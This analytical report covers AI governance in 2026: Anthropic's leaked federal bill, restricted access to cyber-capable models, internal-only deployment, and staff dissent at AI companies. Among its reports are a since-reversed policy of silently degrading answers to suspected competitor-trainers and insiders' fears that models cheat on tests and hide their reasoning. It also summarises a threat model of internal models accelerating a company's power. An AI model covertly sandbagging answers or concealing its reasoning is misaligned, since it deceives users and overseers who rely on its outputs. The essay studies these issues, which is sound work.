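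Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court before it could stop a dangerous model. He thinks the government should be able to stop the model first and argue about it in court later, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, because some catastrophes are irreversible. Under Anthropic's draft, much of the government's evidence would also come from an evaluator that the developer had chosen and was paying. Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

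Nathan Calvin of Encode was angriest that the bill combined a weak federal power with the loss of state powers. He argued that it would leave people less protected than they are now, because it appeared to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a dangerous model. Hashim reads the draft the same way. But Wiblin points out that the clause listing this power isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under the leaked text. Like the others, he still finds the clause hard to explain unless Anthropic meant to take that power from the states.

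Anthropic had also written in June that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", meaning its *Advanced AI Framework*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, concluded that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. If he is right, Anthropic was proposing preemption on terms it had rejected four months earlier.

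### The case for the draft

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June ideas written as a bill. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said its thresholds came from California law, that companies would still be liable for harm below them, and that states could still protect children and whistleblowers. Some members of Congress would not vote for any AI law unless it limited state regulation, so a bill without preemption might not pass.

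He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. This is a serious argument, because officials could extract concessions just by threatening to stop a company's sales. At Anthropic's reported revenue of more than $65 billion a year, an order that stopped all its sales would cost the company at least $1.25 billion a week, which is more than the draft's threshold for damage.

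Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rule-making and emergency shutdowns, and observed that a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about such abuse, because the Trump administration had already banned it from federal work and restricted its best models.

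Fear of a hostile president explains why Anthropic would want a judge to approve each halt. It might also explain why the company left out licences for evaluators, since officials could withhold them for political reasons. But it is a poor reason to weaken the states, which could still act if the president protected a reckless company. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same federal court. The judge would still protect Anthropic from a vindictive official, and the public would no longer depend on one Commerce Secretary to act.

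### What has happened to the draft?

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had promised a revision within days. Cimino said the new text would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He did not say that states could order a shutdown themselves. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

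Amodei's outline of 30 November goes considerably further than the draft. InfoCom reports that he wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states pass stricter ones. Regulators could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Some critics still think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

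The FRONTIER Act is changing in the same direction. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Someone, probably the courts, would have to decide which state laws were "more protective".

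In September, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing a separate Senate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, citing unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. If so, a single company was able to delay a law that would have applied to it. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic thought the bill was too strict or too weak.

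### Improving a law or weakening a check?

A company will say it is contributing expertise whether it improves a law or weakens it, so it helps to ask whether its expertise covers the provision it wants to change. Anthropic knows better than almost anyone what an evaluator must see to judge a model, and its suggestions about access to information seem to have improved on the FRONTIER Act. It has no comparable expertise on whether a California court should be able to halt a model, and it has an obvious interest in the answer, which determines who may overrule the company.

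Outsiders can also ask whether the company would be happy for its least careful rival to have the same freedom. Anthropic may trust itself to choose a demanding evaluator, but Bullock doubts that it would trust OpenAI to do so. Wiblin similarly argues that even if Anthropic's own systems were perfectly safe, it should want somebody to be able to halt a reckless competitor's models. Anthropic's draft would reduce the number of people who could.

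A company's position on a law is better evidence of good faith when taking it hurts the company. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53 because it already published much of what the law requires, though the law made it harder to stop. Opposing the ban on state laws hurt Anthropic more, because it made enemies in the White House. The June framework would have applied only to the largest developers, so it is hard to accuse Anthropic of trying to burden smaller rivals with paperwork.

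Comparing what a company tells different governments is also useful. On 15 October, the day before Politico published its story, Anthropic sent proposals to California's governor, who had asked for advice on further safety measures. According to the Russian article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), the company suggested letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, including its internal use and further development. It also wanted a state-managed fund to pay evaluators, so that the companies being evaluated would not pay them directly.

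Anthropic was thus recommending a power to California that its federal draft seemed designed to take away from every state. It was also recommending a way of paying evaluators that would have addressed one of the main objections to the federal draft. Anthropic may have seen the California proposals as a stopgap until Congress acted, or different employees may have written the two documents without comparing them closely. Outsiders could notice the contradiction only because somebody had given the federal draft to a journalist.

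## Can safety and security measures concentrate power?

A developer can gain power over outsiders without influencing any law, because it decides who can use its models and who can find out about them. It often has a good safety reason to keep both groups small. For example, it can release a dangerous model only to selected customers, use it only inside the company, or keep the details secret from thieves.

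### Who could use Claude Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Criminals could have used the model to exploit such flaws, so Anthropic did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

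Anthropic chose which companies got the model. Any sensible list would have included Amazon and Google, so their inclusion is not evidence of favouritism, even though both are investors in Anthropic. Favouritism is harder to rule out among security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got the model, some of their competitors presumably did not, and Anthropic had published only a general description of whom it wanted to include.

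Access then changed several times:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, become eligible | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| 12 June | All customers lose the newer Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5 | US government |
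| Within weeks | Some American organisations get Mythos 5 back | US government |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but cannot use the model directly | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals can apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest level |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the June group's software could be catastrophic, and that for most of the group it could affect more than 100 million people. Access also became cheaper. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent by a customer, while the latest version costs $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

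Access widened a great deal in six months, which counts against the idea that a company will always keep an advantage. But a new model can start again with a small group, as Mythos 5.1 did, so the gap between favoured customers and everyone else keeps reopening even though access has grown steadily since April. The gap may be getting smaller, since customers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the ordinary programme.

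Restricting Mythos also improved Anthropic's position with the government, because the company would have had much less to offer if anyone could have downloaded it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials, who wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label.

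Officials also wanted a say in who else got the model. They opposed wider access, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. About a month later, Anthropic announced an even larger expansion.

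### OpenAI's testers

OpenAI announced in September that only a small group of "alpha testers" would have full use of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. It said they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company declined to name them, so outsiders knew less about this choice than about Anthropic's. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the abilities it was restricting, because it regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue.

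OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for specialists who need to write working attacks to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's previous models completed advanced hacking requests. The ordinary model completed 1.5 per cent, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 per cent, and the specialised Red model completed 95 per cent. Blue customers met fewer obstacles in everyday defensive work, but they had barely more access than the public to the most powerful uses.

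In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers a successor model, GPT-6 Cyber, and opened the older Red model to everyone in that tier, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. It planned to extend the new model to the whole tier within weeks. It is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money, which should help those that would meet the criteria but could not pay.

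### Models that only the company uses

A restricted release at least tells the public that the model exists. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, are more worried about models that a developer uses only internally. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that could do their jobs might be worth more inside the company than on the market.
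2. Competitors could use the model if the developer sold it. A developer in the lead therefore has a reason to keep it, and to say little about it.
3. The model helps to build a better one, which speeds up the research again. The company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.
4. Outsiders have no product to test, so the company could become powerful enough to disrupt democratic institutions before any government had prepared.

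A company that grows in the usual way has to hire people or win customers, and outsiders can see both. A company that grew like this might do neither, although it would still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

Stix and colleagues add that staff may use versions of a model without the safeguards that customers get, and that a developer has less commercial reason to make a model safe if no customer will see it. They admit that much of this is speculative because companies disclose so little. Their best evidence in April 2025 was a handful of delays between internal use and public release, such as the six months that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 before the public did.

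The second step has not happened so far. Anthropic widely sells Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but more safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also need the revenue from their best models. The first and third steps look more plausible than they did in 2025, because Anthropic now uses unreleased models in its own research and its models are improving faster.

The law requires only limited disclosure of internal use. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, but not when only its own staff use it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn of a danger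 that voters and journalists do not. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the EU, and thought that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. If the courts accept that reading, regulators might be able to demand more of developers without a new law.

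### Secrecy against theft

Developers have good reasons to hide details of their security and training methods, which could help thieves or competitors. SB 53 allows them to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But a redaction can also hide a poor test result, and only someone who reads the original can tell whether it does.

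A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising how good the model is, and few outsiders can test either claim. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and helped write working attacks on 588 others in Linux. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the 81 as serious, which partly confirms that result. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification was limited when the model came out.

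Secrecy can also make a public model harder to judge. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Warning those users would have helped them avoid detection, so there was a security reason for the silence. But neither a user who got a bad answer nor a researcher measuring Claude's abilities could have known whether Claude was bad at the task or Anthropic had deliberately made the answer worse. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

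Some secrets can be checked later. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws that it could not yet safely disclose. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Any change to the text produces a different code, and recovering the text from the code is practically impossible. When Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. A developer could also publish hashes of its safety test results. It could not then rewrite a bad result unnoticed, but nobody could tell from the hashes whether it had run other tests and left them out.

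### The dispute over open weights

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects that a few private companies now decide who can work with the best models and which research they can do, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". The people in charge may be thoughtful, but he does not think good intentions are a system of government. He also thinks secrecy makes AI more dangerous, because medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

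Technology companies made a related case in summer 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its very large open-weight model Kimi K3 and some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 32 companies and organisations urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. News Anyway reports that Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed, that Google joined a day later, and that Anthropic was the only major developer that neither signed nor supported it.

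The signatories did not promise to publish their own best models. OpenAI has written that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", but it keeps its leading models closed. It could consistently oppose a legal ban on open models while judging its own too dangerous to publish, and it would still make that judgment itself.

Hugging Face's experience supports the letter. When the company asked Anthropic's models for help with the July attack by OpenAI's agents, they refused. Forlini reports that it had to use an open Chinese model instead. Without an open model, Hugging Face's response to OpenAI's mistake would have depended on another developer's rules.

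The main reply is that nobody can undo an open release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get the copies back, and users can remove the safeguards. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. After receiving the government's order at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic said the same day that it had to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 abruptly for every customer. No government could have Kimi K3 withdrawn this way, because its weights are already public.

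A developer that restricts a model can still release it later, which is a strong argument for restricting a model when its dangers are uncertain. But the ability to recall a model from all its users gives the developer, and any government that can give the developer orders, power over everyone who relies on the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries after the June shutdown.

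Konwinski accepts some limits on openness. He proposes a research commons, in which universities and companies would share computing power and access to advanced models. He concedes that it could not match the largest developers' budgets. The commons would also have to decide who could use the most dangerous models, so it would transfer control over access to a more public institution rather than remove it.

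### How much is a short lead worth?

Open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A short lead limits both the power and the safety benefit that come from restricting a model, because excluded customers and criminals can soon get a similar model elsewhere.

However, a brief restriction could produce a lasting gain in safety and only a temporary gain in power. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the repair, they stay protected from it even if everyone gets an equally capable model. The safety gain depends on how fast people can repair software, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now slower than finding them.

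The advantage could last longer in other ways. A spy agency with early access could break into a system, install a hidden way back in, and keep its access after the flaw is fixed. Each new model also renews the lead. If AI progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the rate METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a competitor that stays six months behind will lack advances that would once have taken more than eleven months.

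The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers already complain that the limits on Blue access put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. As open models improve, a developer will find it harder to justify refusing access to an honest defender.

### Giving the company less discretion

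Anthropic published the criteria in its October rules, so applicants can see what they need and outsiders can ask whether the requirements are fair. Under the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier in two days, after an identity check and a description of the applicant's work. A security testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, and smaller firms can offer other evidence.

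Anthropic still has a lot of discretion. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the application goes to Anthropic again. Firms that want to sell security services or products based on this access need separate approval for each one. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, so it may have to decide whether to approve competing products. An outside reviewer would be particularly useful for those decisions, even if Anthropic has never treated a competitor unfairly.

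Anthropic gives more protection to the services firms in its commercial partner programme. It normally moves them to a lower rank only at an annual review, after 90 days' notice and a chance to correct the problem. Anthropic could not reasonably give a suspected hacker 90 days' notice, but it could suspend the account immediately and let someone outside the company decide within two weeks whether to restore it. This would add little risk, and Anthropic would no longer decide whether its own suspicions were justified.

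An outside body could also choose the recipients in the first place. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing, though it did not say that this body should control access to its models. The US government already helps to review the top tier, but it is a poor substitute for an independent body because it wanted Mythos for itself while opposing access for other companies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also says the June order gave no specific details of the danger. A single body that controlled access for all developers would leave the firms it rejected with no alternative, whereas a firm that Anthropic turns down today can try OpenAI.

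Time limits would put the burden of proof on the developer. A restriction might end after six months unless the outside body agreed that the model was still too dangerous. The body would consider how many of the flaws found by the model had been fixed and whether an open model could already do the same. An automatic end date would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because there may be no fix to wait for.

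Developers can sometimes share the benefits of a model without choosing between customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that give users a suggested repair or a security alert but no way to ask the model for an attack. Many more people can safely use such tools, but they spread the model's benefits more than they spread power, because the developer keeps full control of the model.

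None of these designs covers models that outsiders cannot apply to use. For such models, Stix and colleagues recommend an oversight board within the company, rules on which employees can use each model, and reports to selected officials before internal use begins. The reports matter more than the board, which the company would presumably appoint, because they would let someone outside the company object before a model started work on its successor.

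## When has internal dissent changed what a company did?

When a developer keeps a model to itself, its employees may be the only people who can object, because nobody else knows the model exists. In a passage of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quoted by The Hill, current and former employees of leading developers wrote that without effective government oversight they were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public".

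Employees can also notice gradual changes that outsiders miss. An engineer who has tested five models may remember having six weeks for the first and nine days for the latest, even though the company's published policy has called for "adequate testing" throughout. But she may also get used to the shorter tests, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. And companies can limit what their staff see, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it stopped promising its full risk reports to all regular staff.

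### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose, because people attached to an organisation will put up with more before leaving and may try harder to improve it.

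Resignations can weaken dissent inside a company. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient even though lorries were taking its customers. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the railway could survive without their money because the state covered its losses. A company can lose its internal critics in the same way. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 leading researchers oppose a plan. If ten of them resign, the opponents' share falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, or to 10 per cent if the company fills the vacancies with people who like the plan.

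Loyalty can also keep critics quiet. Hirschman discussed American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but stayed in government, partly because they thought the policy would be even worse without them. The worse the policy became, the stronger this reason seemed. An employee who reasons this way during a gradual change may never find a good moment to leave.

### Why AI researchers are hard to ignore

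A threat to leave matters more when the company can't easily replace the person. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, reports one accomplished technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but star researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. Many of these jobs require knowledge that takes years to acquire, so a developer that lost its best researchers could not quickly replace them.

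The article also describes the limits of this power. Probably no single employee can stop a release, executives control training budgets, and critics who resign are often replaced by people with similar ideas. Researchers' bargaining power may also shrink as AI does more of their work. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the company's code. A company that can do more with fewer people has less to fear from a walkout, though the figure doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 80 per cent of its engineers.

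### Google and Project Maven

The clearest success for dissenting staff was at Google in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, still less than 5 per cent of the staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen people resigned.

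On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

Newspapers had covered the protest widely, and hundreds of academics had supported it. The contract was also small, about $9 million by Google's account, although internal emails suggested that such work could eventually bring in $250 million a year. These factors made it easier for Google to give in. But Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is direct evidence that the protest influenced the decision. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

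The pledge also seems to have affected later decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required certifications. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a similar contract worth up to $9 billion.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. An informed outsider could accept that argument. The employees' position had also weakened, since Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023 and in 2024 had dismissed about 50 people after protests over another contract.

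The pledge lasted more than six years, so the protest achieved a good deal. But the pledge was in a document that Google's executives controlled, and the employees had won no say in whether the executives could later delete the pledge.

### The resignations of February 2026

Two researchers left their companies publicly in the same week of February 2026. According to Scripps News, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to ensure an organisation's values really governed what it did. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he planned to write poetry. His letter did not ask Anthropic to change a particular decision. About two weeks later, the company replaced its pledge to pause with a conditional one.

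Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, but the company went ahead with the advertisements. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody yet understood. Her proposed alternatives included binding independent oversight of how the company used personal data.

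Neither resignation had a visible effect on the company, though colleagues may have raised the same concerns in private and had more success.

### The Pentagon contracts

Later that month, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to refuse the same demands.

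OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after the government had banned Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected similar limits, but critics thought the wording could still allow mass surveillance. Within days he admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and said the company would add an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

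The staff who signed wanted their companies to stand with Anthropic, but OpenAI kept the contract and changed its wording. Customers may have had as much influence on that change as employees did. Many people were deleting ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories that day, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026). More than 1,300 people had signed by September.

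Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a rough count by company, using LinkedIn to estimate the number of employees:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

This statement was probably not dissent. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic had said in early June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

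The statement asked the government to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask any company to slow down immediately, so executives could agree without giving anything up. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers made it about as strong as they could without losing important signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence, complained that the organisers had understated the danger.

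Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to employees' concerns. The attack on Hugging Face better explains OpenAI's pause, since Altman had said by 30 July that the attack had forced the company to pause training. When OpenAI gave details in August, it cited the growing risks of building and testing models internally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Employees may still have argued for a longer pause than executives would otherwise have chosen.

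### Jacob Coxon and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wanted American developers to agree to slow down together. He told a reporter that his worry had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" and that "eventually it kind of snapped". An Anthropic employee said Coxon "took the group chat public", according to a *New York Times* report republished by *The Irish Times*.

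Others then spoke up while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar warnings, and some employees urged executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. As far as is publicly known, the coalition has not yet affected a company's decision.

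Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Citing safety, Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

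The timing suggests that Coxon had an effect, but there are several other explanations. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said his views had hardened because AI was starting to help build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the need to slow down for weeks. METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, must have begun by 20 August, so the company was already giving outsiders confidential access before Coxon left. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions, but does not endorse, some readers' suspicion that Amodei was advertising Anthropic before its listing.

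Coxon probably had more influence on when Amodei spoke and how many people listened than on Amodei's beliefs. Romero thinks the essay was likely to be well received because others had prepared the public for it. Executives also feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, and public alarm makes it easier to ask the government for help with the legal problem.

Anthropic has only partly kept its promise to outside evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says both companies have given these evaluators some access, but not as much as an employee would have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

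### The disagreements of November

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described divisions inside both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, insiders worried that models had learned to cheat on their tests and hide their reasoning. Some wanted to stop training more powerful models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

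Mint describes a conflict between worried workers and managers who want to stay in the race, but some senior people were worried too. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called two days earlier for a limit on the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. Neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had released new models on 17 November and added another to ChatGPT on the 23rd.

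Six days after Mills's article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the article, or the employees behind it, forced him to act. Staff pressure in September might have contributed to the delay, but Amodei attributed it to security and to making the model's values more reliable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

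Employees who persuaded a company to keep its new models internal as a safety measure would also increase the company's power. An Anthropic spokesperson made the related point that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Does pressure from insiders work well for its cost?

Wiblin argues that holding AI companies to account has a "pretty remarkable" record, considering how little effort people have put into it. He gives two reasons: many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and executives fear that staff will leave, or that recruits will stay away, if the company looks like the villain. His claim covers journalists and outside campaigners as well as staff. The record of staff alone is mixed:

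| Action | Most that staff can plausibly claim | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Decision changed, then undone in 2025 | Bad publicity over a small contract |
| Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026 | No visible effect | None needed |
| Pentagon letter, February–March | Wording changed | Customers were leaving OpenAI |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Decision delayed, through OpenAI's training pause | The attack on Hugging Face |
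| Coxon and his colleagues, September | Decision changed, on outside evaluators | Executives' existing worries and plans |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September | No visible effect | None needed |
| Disagreements reported in November | No visible effect | Anthropic had already delayed training |

Only the Google case has strong evidence that employees changed a decision. The Google letter was unusual because it made a specific demand about one contract, which was small and about to expire. The campaigns of 2026 mostly asked companies or governments to slow an entire industry, which would cost far more and no single company could do alone.

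Wiblin could still be right that dissent achieves a lot for the effort involved. If 1,300 people each spent half an hour on the July statement, they used 650 hours, or about sixteen weeks of one person's working time. A letter that takes so little time would be worth writing even if it had only a small chance of leading to better safeguards. Resignation has greater downsides, because the person loses a job and the company loses a critic. People also remember successful protests better than failed ones, so protest probably seems more effective than it is.

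Amodei's account of how new recruits made rivals more interested in Anthropic's practices gives some support to the claim about recruitment. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, in which case rivals will overestimate how much it matters to other candidates. Companies can also respond to critics by getting rid of their teams. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company sets up a team to prevent harm, loses interest, dissolves the team after its members speak out, and then says that the work is everyone's responsibility.

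Wiblin also urged Anthropic's staff to object to its draft federal bill. About six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking Congress to let states pass stricter safety laws. This is a substantial change, but politicians, journalists and outside experts had all attacked the draft, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much its staff contributed to the change.

### Whose interests do employees represent?

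Nobody elected these employees, and most people affected by AI will never work for a developer. Google's staff had persuaded their company to stop helping the armed forces of a democracy. Even someone who disliked Project Maven could reasonably object to that if they think elected governments should decide how to fight wars. Researchers Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa make a different complaint in *The Indian Express*, arguing that the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going wrong.

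Employees may also profit from the company's growth. The Brookings article argues that staff usually have less reason than executives to maximise the share price, but a researcher paid millions in shares has a strong reason to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board took Altman back, and many of them were expecting to sell shares. Their threat was the most powerful staff action in the industry's history, and it weakened the board.

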